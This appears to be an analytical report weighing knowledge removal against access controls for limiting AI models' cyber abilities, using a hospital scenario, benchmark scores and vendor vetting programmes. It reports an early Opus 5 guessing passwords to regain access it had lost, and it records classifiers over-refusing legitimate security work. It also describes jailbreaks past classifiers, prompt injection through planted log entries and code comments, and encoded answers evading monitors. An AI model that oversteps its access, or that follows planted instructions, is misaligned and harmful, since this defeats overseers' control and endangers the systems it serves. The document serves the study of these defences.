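If a hospital switches off a model's security module before asking it to write patches, the model may no longer recognise the flaws it has to fix. The risk depends on entanglement, the overlap between the knowledge needed to repair a flaw and the knowledge needed to exploit it. The overlap is almost complete for some flaws and only partial for others.

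### One flaw, three jobs

Suppose the hospital's website shows each patient's discharge letter at an address that ends in a number, such as 1042. The program checks that the user has logged in, but not that letter 1042 is theirs.

A reviewer has to imagine a patient changing 1042 to 1043 and reading a stranger's letter to recognise this flaw, then log in with a test account and make that change to prove that it matters. A programmer repairs it by adding a check that the letter belongs to the person asking, then looks for the same gap on other pages, such as the one for blood tests. All three jobs require knowing that people can ask a program for things it never offered them. A thief needs only the same knowledge and a short program that counts upwards. A model without that knowledge would read the code, see that it checks for a login, and report no problem.

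Defensive knowledge is easier to separate from offensive knowledge in the earlier example of the missing length check, because a patch writer can fix the bug without knowing how to use the crash to take control of the machine.

Removing security knowledge could also make a model worse at ordinary programming. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to identify and avoid similar ones in new situations. This is plausible, though they argue it from general principles and don't report an experiment. If the model that builds the hospital's next web page has never learned that people change the numbers in web addresses, it may well write the same flaw again.

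### Sorting the skills

Anthropic sorts security skills by who benefits from them when it decides what its classifiers should block. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic released in July, classes secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to incidents as benign. Anthropic also lets everyone use the model to find flaws in source code, but blocks searching for them in binaries, which are programs in the form a machine runs, because attackers usually have only the binary. Sorting skills in a similar way can help decide what a model should learn. The last two columns below are judgements, not measurements.

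| Skill | Use to an attacker | What a defender loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure coding and patching known flaws | Small | Nearly everything |
| Finding flaws in source code | Large if the code is public | Most code review |
| Finding flaws in binaries | Large | Checks on bought software |
| Turning a crash into control of a machine | Very large | Proof of severity, penetration tests |
| Writing ransomware or hidden remote controls | Very large | Little |

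Only the last row is close to pure attack, and even that row matters to malware analysts, who have to recognise such programs without writing them. The distinction between source code and binaries is based on who usually has the source code, so it can count defensive work as attack. A hospital, for example, buys much of its software and many of its devices without source code. RouterOS is also closed-source, so the Polish team that exposed its flaws was doing defensive work without the source code.

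Some attacks need none of these skills. During Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5, an early version accidentally got logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Removing everything in the table's last two rows would not have prevented that.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Two of Anthropic's releases give a rough idea of what happens when a developer tries to limit cyber ability in a real product. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which presumably means reducing them more than its other abilities. It did not explain the method or say how large a reduction it was aiming for. It described the model as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, particularly on the hardest tasks.

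The new model's cyber scores rose much less than that description suggests. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%, according to gentic.news, which calls the flat result a policy choice. That may be true, but the scores can't establish it. The difference is about ten tasks, which could easily be chance, and changes in how Anthropic measured Opus 4.6 moved its score far more. *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 only 67% on the same test.

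In another test, the model is given crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and has to build a working exploit from one of them. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports from the model's system card that Opus 4.7 got part of the way in 45.2% of attempts, about twice as often as Opus 4.6. But it produced a complete exploit in only 1.2%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview.

A successful reduction might produce this pattern, in which the model improves at the early steps and hardly at all at the last one, but so might ordinary progress in a model that is not yet good enough to finish. Telling the two apart would require testing a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, and Anthropic has not published results for one.

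### Claude Opus 5

Three months later, *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described a simpler approach, in which Anthropic intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8 in May.

Anthropic withheld practice, in which a model attempts exercises and training reinforces whatever worked. This is different from filtering the training data. The system card mentions data filtering in general terms but not the removal of security text, so Opus 5 has presumably read a great deal about hacking. The results therefore don't show how a model would perform if it had never read about hacking.

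The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards switched off, so they measure the models' abilities rather than what users can get them to do.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
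| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 places to send input to open-source programs, with no hint about what might be wrong. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and gives the model five attempts at each flaw in each of two settings. CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, simulates attacks with many stages that depend on one another.

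Opus 5 was as good as Mythos 5 at making programs crash, but it completed fewer exploits. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, but that evidence is less convincing because the test gives the model the crashes. Partial success on that test means the model chose a promising crash and gained some control over the program. This helps in judging a bug's severity, but it is already part of an attack.

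All the exploit tests except CyScenarioBench also concern memory-handling errors, where exploiting a flaw takes the most skill beyond finding it. They provide little evidence about flaws like the numbered letters, where finding the flaw is nearly the same as exploiting it. A model with Opus 5's profile might be almost as dangerous as Mythos 5 to a website full of such flaws.

Avoiding cyber practice does not appear to have hurt the model's general programming. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, where it beat every other model. On CursorBench, another coding test, it came within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model at the time. Such a model could be very well suited to writing the hospital's patches, but these tests do not check whether an attacker could get around a patch. The closest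 thing to evidence is one example from the announcement, in which Opus 5 fixed an unusual case that the existing patch for a package manager had missed. Anthropic chose the example, and it may not have involved security.

### Why the UK institute saw less of a gap

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a harder network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model had, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.

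The institute builds these networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, according to its findings in Anthropic's system card. An attacker can get through many such networks without writing a new exploit. The institute judges Opus 5 capable of attacking small, poorly secured company networks once it is inside. The model's lower exploit scores therefore mean little extra safety for a hospital with old machines and shared passwords. However, nobody responded to alarms in the simulations, and a staffed security team might stop the same attack.

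### How much did the training choice do?

The Firefox test allows a rough comparison of three models whose cyber ability Anthropic had tried to limit. Opus 4.7 completed exploits in 1.2% of attempts, Opus 4.8 in 8.8% and Opus 5 in 52.4%. The models appeared within about three months of one another, so even if the restrictions slowed the increase, they did not stop it for long. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's improvement to its becoming more capable in general.

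The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to explain. One possible cause is the lack of practice, since Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many tests outside security, where a generally weaker model would also have trailed. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks the avoided training is part of the reason the model can't chain exploits together as Mythos 5 does.

But Opus 5 and Mythos Preview may also differ in size or in other parts of their training. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, architecture or training data. Anthropic said in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability emerged from better coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a model can complete 72% of the Firefox exploits without targeted practice, and Opus 5's shortfall might have a cause other than a lack of such practice.

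The gap has lasted into the next generation of models. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. This result is useful for choosing a product, but it doesn't show what causes the gap, because the two models again differ in many ways at once. Avoiding practice probably contributed to the gap in exploit writing, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

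### Reading the missing knowledge

Even if a developer keeps knowledge out of the weights, the model may get it back by reading. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the models they had trained on data with biology text filtered out. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The models answered once from memory and once with the relevant abstract provided. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract.

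The researchers deliberately made the test easy by asking for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract in front of them. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can answer simple questions about a text it is given, but not that it can carry out a difficult procedure from instructions. In security, facts would be very easy to restore, since a model that has never seen a router's factory password can use it as soon as a web page supplies it. A guide to exploiting one program is less immediately useful against another, because the attacker has to adapt it, and the model may lack the skill to do so.

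O'Brien and colleagues found that a method called circuit breaking could prevent the models from using the abstracts. The method trains a model to scramble its activations when the forbidden subject comes up, much as RMU does. Combining circuit breaking with filtering worked better than either alone, but an attack that both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts defeated every combination. Circuit breaking has the same drawback for the hospital as unlearning, because the hospital's log analyst has to read about attacks.

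The hospital could instead control what the model reads, for example by replacing web search with approved documents that explain how to recognise attacks but not how to carry them out. This would help more against a model that goes beyond its task on its own than against prompt injection, because an outsider who plants an instruction can plant the missing knowledge beside it. A hostile log entry could include the exact command to run, which the analyst would not need to understand. In that case, the analyst's lack of permission to run commands would protect the hospital.

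### Working it out

A model may also be able to reconstruct missing knowledge from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. Such an ability draws on many pieces of knowledge, so deleting one may do little if the model can work it out from the others.

The length check shows how this might happen. Suppose a model has never read about attacks on memory. It still knows that a program stores the name next to other data, that copying too many bytes overwrites whatever follows, and that some of that data determines which instruction the program runs next. Programmers need these facts to track down crashes. Together, the facts nearly describe the attack, although getting past modern protections takes much more work.

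Barez and colleagues present this as an open problem and do not measure how often it happens. Opus 5 is only weak evidence, because it had probably read about such attacks and did not need to reinvent them. A filtered coding model of similar ability would be a much better test.

Later training might do some of this rebuilding unintentionally. A model that practises repairing crashes learns to trace which input reached which part of memory, which is also an early step in writing an exploit. Filtered biology models did not regain the missing knowledge after further training on Wikipedia, but that is a much weaker test, because reading an encyclopedia develops laboratory skills far less than programming practice develops security skills. A developer who filters out exploits before pretraining would therefore need to repeat the cyber tests after each later training stage. If the scores rose,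 the developer would have to either remove the skill again or stop the practice that made the model good at programming.

### Does delay still help?

A serious objection to withholding hacking knowledge is that a model could rebuild it using the same abilities that make it useful for programming, such as tracing a program and imagining unusual inputs. A developer could prevent this only by making the model worse at programming. Withholding the knowledge also makes less difference the more capable the model is.

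The objection is stronger against the claim that ignorance will last than against the claim that ignorance makes an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice. Working something out takes more steps than remembering it, and some of those steps may be wrong. How much this helps depends on who is running the model.

Extra cost is often a small obstacle for a criminal who runs a model privately. The UK institute allowed Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated network. At Anthropic's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, an attempt costs at most $2,500. If missing knowledge made an attack take ten times as many tokens, the maximum would rise to $25,000. That might deter a teenager, but it would matter little to a ransomware gang that expects a large payment.

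Delay can matter more when defenders are trying to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it. In the Java case, a working exploit took two hours once the researcher had found the flaw. If it had taken 20, the extra 18 hours would have helped a hospital that updates its systems every night, but would have made almost no difference to one that takes three months to install critical patches.

More time doesn't always make up for missing skill, either. In one setting of ExploitBench, the testers told a model to keep trying whenever it gave up early. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps towards a complete exploit, still short of Mythos 5's 10.80. But attempts still had a fixed limit, and an attacker might set a much higher one.

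The strongest part of the reply is that a model's searches are visible, but this helps only where someone is monitoring them. If the hospital's log analyst starts searching for ways around a login, the search is unusual enough to raise an alarm, whereas a model that already knew a way might act in a single step. A penetration tester makes the same searches every day, so they wouldn't look unusual, and nobody monitors the searches on a criminal's own computer. Ignorance is therefore more useful for restraining models the hospital runs and monitors than for restraining attackers.

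### When to withhold

A simple rule is to withhold knowledge when the harm it is expected to prevent is worth more than the flaws and attacks the model would then miss. In symbols, withhold if

*p* × *H* × *r* > *n* × *m* × *v*

On the left, *p* is the chance each year that the model gets hijacked or seriously oversteps its task, *H* is the harm if that happens when the model has full knowledge, and *r* is the share of that harm that withholding the knowledge would prevent. On the right, *n* is the number of real problems the fully informed model would catch in a year, *m* is the share it would miss without that knowledge, and *v* is the average value of catching one.

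All the numbers below are invented. They compare the hospital's log analyst with its penetration tester to help decide whether to withhold the skill of writing exploits.

| | Log analyst | Penetration tester |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of a serious incident | 2% | 1% |
| *H*, harm with full knowledge | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| *r*, share of harm prevented | 50% | 80% |
| **Harm avoided** | **$50,000** | **$40,000** |
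| *n*, problems caught per year | 40 | 20 |
| *m*, extra share missed | 2% | 60% |
| *v*, value of each | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Value lost** | **$16,000** | **$240,000** |

Based on these numbers, the hospital should withhold the skill from the log analyst and leave it with the penetration tester. The analyst has a higher *p* because it constantly reads text from outsiders, and the tester has a much higher *m* because writing exploits is a large part of its job.

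Whether withholding knowledge from the analyst is worthwhile depends heavily on whether it stays ignorant. If it can search the web freely and find most of what it lacks, *r* might fall to 10%. Withholding would then prevent only $10,000 of harm and cost $16,000 in missed attacks. The hospital would do better to restrict the search tool than to give the knowledge back, because restricting the tool restores *r*.

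The result also depends on the analyst's *m*. With *r* at 50%, withholding breaks even when the analyst misses an extra 6.25% of attacks, or two and a half of the 40. One attack could also be far worse than the $20,000 average. Suppose one of the 40 is a major break-in that would cost $2,000,000 if nobody caught it, and withholding makes the analyst 5 percentage points more likely to miss it. That alone is an expected loss of $100,000, twice the harm avoided. Crude unlearning could cause this kind of failure because it can make a model worse at processing the words in attack logs.

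For the penetration tester, withholding costs more than it saves at any value of *r*. Even if it prevented all the harm, it would save $50,000 and cost $240,000. The chance of a serious incident would have to rise from 1% to 6% for the savings to equal the cost.

Hiring a human tester as well could change the answer, though. If the tester would find 90% of what the model misses, the hospital's loss would fall to $24,000. The tester's $10,000 fee would bring the total to $34,000, slightly less than the $40,000 of harm avoided. The case for giving a model exploit skills is therefore strongest at a hospital that can't find or afford such a tester.

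The hospital's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. A developer that offers the same model to everyone must also count attacks by criminals who use it, so *p* and *H* may both be far larger. The developer could therefore reasonably withhold a skill even if the hospital would be right to want it for protecting its own network.

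## How does limiting knowledge compare with limiting who may use a model?

A developer worried about criminals can control who uses its model instead of limiting what the model knows about hacking. This is mainly what Anthropic and OpenAI do now. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public in June with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations.

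### Refusals and classifiers

Classifiers are meant to catch requests that refusal training misses. Anthropic uses two stages for Claude Opus 5. First, a small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, or internal signals. This may let the probe detect a dangerous subject even when the wording hides it. If it flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation and helps decide whether to block it.

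Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks that an agent carries out alone. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the hospital might still get its patch.

### Fable 5's four categories

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. The classifiers should always block one of these, *prohibited use*, which includes writing ransomware. Defenders use some techniques in this category, such as getting past antivirus software, but Anthropic thinks attackers gain far more from them.

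Developing an exploit is *high-risk dual use*. Penetration testers do it every day, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine either, so Anthropic blocks such requests from the general public.

Scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet is *low-risk dual use*. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a precaution. Fixing a known flaw and analysing logs are both *benign use*, and blocking either is probably a mistake.

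The hospital's patch writer and log analyst therefore do benign work, and its penetration tester does high-risk work. The code reviewer's work was harder to classify. Anthropic originally treated the search for a flaw as low-risk if other widely available models could find that flaw, and as high-risk otherwise. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before finding it, so a classifier's label based only on the request is a guess. In September Anthropic relaxed this rule for source code in Fable 5.1, as it already had for Opus 5.

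### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who disguises a request slightly is still likely to be blocked. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose that a developer receives 10,200 security requests in a day, 200 of them from attackers. These numbers are invented:

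| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 180 of 200 | 196 of 200 |
| Honest requests blocked | 100 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 |
| Honest share of all blocked requests | 36% | 84% |

The wider margin blocks 16 more attacker requests and 900 more honest ones, or about 56 honest requests for each extra attacker request. Most of the people it blocks are honest because honest users far outnumber attackers.

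Longer jobs are more likely to be interrupted. If the hospital's agent sends 50 requests while repairing a program, and each has a separate 1% chance of being blocked, there is about a 39% chance of at least one interruption. At 10%, an interruption is almost certain. An attacker whose plan needs many suspicious requests is also more likely to be blocked at least once, but can reword a blocked request or split it into questions that look harmless.

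### Measured block rates

Anthropic reports how often its classifiers interfered with Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 difficult tasks that a model does by typing commands. The tasks lean towards science and engineering, such as physics simulation and computational biology, so most should have little to do with hacking. For Opus 5, the classifiers refused 5% of the agent's calls to the model, and these refusals occurred in 4% of attempts. For Fable 5, they flagged 42% of calls, across 26% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol triggered no blocks, which could mean that OpenAI's classifiers are more precise or just less strict.

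The blocks must have been concentrated in particular tasks, because if they had occurred at random, nearly every attempt with Fable 5 would have included one. Anthropic does not break the figures down by subject, so some blocks may have come from classifiers meant to detect help with biological weapons.

Whenever a classifier blocked Fable 5 during the test, Opus 4.8 took over, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, while Opus 4.8 scored only 18.7% on its own. Opus 5 scored 44.4%, although Anthropic considers it no more capable overall than Fable 5.

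Outside testing also suggests that a stricter classifier can make a model worse at ordinary software work. Anthropic added one when it re-released Fable 5 in July, and warned that it would flag more ordinary coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model then scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, about 10 points less than in June. This cut its lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%, by about half. Mercor attributes the fall to the classifier.

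Security professionals had already complained about the June version. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said it refused anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. These are individual reports, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates as a common problem for defenders across the leading models.

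### Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Vetting is meant to spare defenders these blocks. Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 participants, including Microsoft and Nvidia. In June, Anthropic added 150 more organisations, some in healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A separate Cyber Verification Program reduced blocks for approved security teams using the Opus and Sonnet models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic combined the two on 6 October.

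The combined programme has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these conditions, as they stood in early December 2026:

| Tier | Main work it allows | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
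| Specialized | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and similar targets | Organisations | 25 | None |

Each tier includes the work of the tiers above it in the table. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access, and Anthropic has moved the Glasswing members into that tier. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. It also requires most members to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse.

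Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of its access tiers. Claude Opus 5.5 had five attempts at each of ten simulated attacks from CyScenarioBench. Without vetted access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the model succeeded in the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34.

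The 34 successes amount to 68%, close to the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model without any safeguards. So once an organisation reaches the Red Team tier, classifiers hardly limit this kind of attack, and safety depends on having chosen the right organisation. Because the test used exercises that were plainly attacks, it doesn't show how often somebody with Defense Access could get a disguised request through.

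The hospital could probably get Defense Access for its log analyst. It might need this access for malware analysis, for example, which Anthropic listed as benign for Fable 5, though it warns that its classifiers may still interrupt this work. From 15 December, the hospital would also need login methods that resist phishing and could no longer use long-lived access keys.

Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house team must provide evidence of the organisation's security programme, such as a recognised certificate, and show that its testers are qualified. It must also run background checks and control which outside systems its machines can reach. A small hospital probably has no such team, and Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply instead.

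### Daybreak Blue and Red

In August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT‑5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen other customers' security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models with special security training, which at the time included the new GPT‑5.6‑Cyber.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol complies with 1.5% of the requests defenders usually make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities, and that Blue raises this to 2.0%. These figures seem doubtful, because they would mean that OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders even though it refuses 98% of these requests.

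OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often its models complete requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. The low rate for Blue is unsurprising, since OpenAI directs customers who do this kind of work to Red. The announcement gives no completion rate for code review or the other jobs that Blue is for.

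Blue removes the classifiers but keeps the model's training to refuse. Removing the classifiers raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so the refusal training alone stopped nearly all of these requests.

GPT‑5.6 Sol can write advanced exploits, even though it refused 98% of advanced requests in one test. OpenAI reports that on ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT‑5.6‑Cyber under the standard limits. Sol presumably helped there because the test looks more like legitimate research. An attacker who can imitate legitimate research might get the same help.

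OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards bring extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour. It checks customers' identities, monitors their use, and since September has required individual users to have a hardware security key. It also encourages them to turn on a system that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out.

### Clients who get the findings but never the model

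A hospital that can't qualify for Red can hire a company that qualifies. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* describes how approved partners use OpenAI's models on a client's systems without giving the client access to the models. OpenAI named 16 partners in August, including IBM, KPMG, CrowdStrike and Cisco. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement, in which the security firm's staff review the model's output and the client sees only the reviewed results.

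Giving a model to security firms lets the small organisations they serve benefit from skills those organisations could not safely manage themselves, as Sophos, one of OpenAI's partners, argues in support of OpenAI's programme. The developer also has to vet only a few dozen firms instead of thousands of hospitals.

But the hospital now has to trust the partner too. The partner holds a list of the hospital's flaws, and perhaps those of hundreds of other clients, which makes it an attractive target. A planted comment in the hospital's code can mislead the partner's model as easily as the hospital's own. The protections also vary by contract, so the hospital should ask which ones it is getting.

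The hospital also sees less of the evidence. If the report lists 12 flaws, the hospital can't tell whether the model found only 12 or found 40 and someone discarded 28. It can still ask for steps to reproduce each flaw and a list of what the model checked, since neither requires the partner to hand over the model.

### How the approaches compare

The entries below are judgements based on the evidence so far. "Removing knowledge" covers data filtering, successful unlearning and deleting a module, but not switching a module off.

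| Danger | Refusals and classifiers | Vetting | Removing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Stop most open requests, but a jailbreak may work | Denies them the less restricted versions | Leaves less for a jailbreak to bring out |
| Misuse by vetted users | Weaker at each higher tier | Discourages it and helps to trace it | No help if the user's version has the knowledge |
| Stolen or published weights | Little help, since a thief can run the model without classifiers and train away refusals | No help | Helps until somebody restores the knowledge |
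| Hijacking | May block an obvious attack | Little help, because the attacker uses the victim's access | Less damage, unless the planted text supplies what is missing |
| A model that oversteps its task | May block an obvious attack | Little help by itself | Less damage from skilled attacks, none prevented with guessed passwords |

Vetting users helps least when the user is honest and the model is the problem. If the model doing the hospital's approved penetration testing reads a file containing hostile instructions, the hospital's good reputation won't stop the model from following them, and approval has removed some of the blocks that might have. The security controls that come with approval, such as limits on outside connections, probably protect the hospital more here than the identity check does.

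### The case for limiting access

Limiting access lets defenders use everything the model can do. That matters most for work such as penetration testing, where removing the knowledge would remove the reason for using the model. Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but this figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and outsiders can't easily check flaws in private systems.

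A developer can also change limits on a model's use quickly, whereas correcting a data filter can mean training the model again. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. If a vetted customer turns out to be dishonest, the developer can end its access.

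The strongest practical argument for limiting who may use a model, rather than what it knows, is that systems for doing so already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI have measured what their safeguards block in real products. Nobody has shown that a large model can lose its ability to hack and still program well.

### The case for limiting knowledge

Limiting who may use a model can also cut off legitimate users, as the same June episode shows. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. A hospital that depended on it would have gone nearly three weeks without it, while attackers could still use other models.

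Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in making the bypass look minor, but the test illustrates why a developer has trouble reassuring a government when the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Each new bypass raises the question of what else the model might reveal. If a public model lacked that knowledge, a bypass would reveal much less.

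Anthropic has proposed answering that question more consistently by scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it leads to an attack and how hard it is to discover. One example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used Java software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before the public knew about the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

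Both approaches become less useful over time. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, restricting who may use that skill in another model, or removing the skill from it, mostly inconveniences that model's honest users.

Limiting access also excludes people. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, however skilled. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and whether somebody could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they could exclude a hospital because of the country it is in. When Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 in June, a set of US organisations got it first.

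A model without dangerous knowledge would need fewer checks on its users. Its developer could offer it to a clinic in any country without inspecting the clinic's security programme or keeping its data to watch for misuse. Hospitals would find this especially useful, since their data may include patient records. But the model would have to remain good enough at defensive work to be worth having.

### Combining the two

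In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes using the removable part of a model for some of the checking. He objects that unlearning also takes knowledge away from honest users, and that refusal training and ordinary classifiers judge a person's purpose from text that the person can make up.

Wybitul would instead check something harder to fake, such as whether a recognised institution confirms that the user works there. The developer would decide in advance which subjects need such confirmation. Most requests would not need it, requests about advanced cybersecurity would, and clearly harmful requests would be refused no matter who made them.

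He suggests giving the model a small expert module for each restricted subject, so that the system can detect when a request touches one. Like GRAM, the design uses gradient routing to put the specialised knowledge in these modules. But the developer wouldn't have to switch a module on beforehand, because a gate in the model would learn to activate it whenever its knowledge is needed. The activation would trigger a check of the user's credentials. If a user without the right credentials asked for an exploit, the security module would activate and the system would stop the answer. If the user were an approved penetration tester, the system would let the answer continue and keep a record.

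Wybitul's gate is attractive mainly because the detector is part of the model. He worries that a separate classifier has to be small to be fast, so a capable model might produce something the classifier doesn't understand, such as an encoded answer. Anthropic's probe already addresses part of this problem by reading the model's activations. Wybitul argues that his gate would be more reliable than a probe because the model would have to open it to use the knowledge behind it.

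That argument depends on the knowledge being only in the module. If the rest of the model could work out the exploit from ordinary programming knowledge, the gate might stay closed and nobody would check the user's credentials. The gate could also open too often, since a log analyst reading about an attack might activate the security module all day without doing anything dangerous. The word "solve" in Wybitul's title is premature, because he did not test the design and lists false alarms, missed cases, privacy and unequal access among its unsolved problems.

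Credentials would have to be tied to the job as well as the institution. Suppose the hospital passes every check, and then a planted instruction takes over its log analyst. If the system checked only the hospital's credentials, it would open the security module for the attacker. Anthropic already advises approved organisations to give each team only the tier it needs and to keep the tiers in separate workspaces. The hospital could apply the same advice to modules by giving its penetration tester access to exploit knowledge for the week of the test and never giving the log analyst that access.
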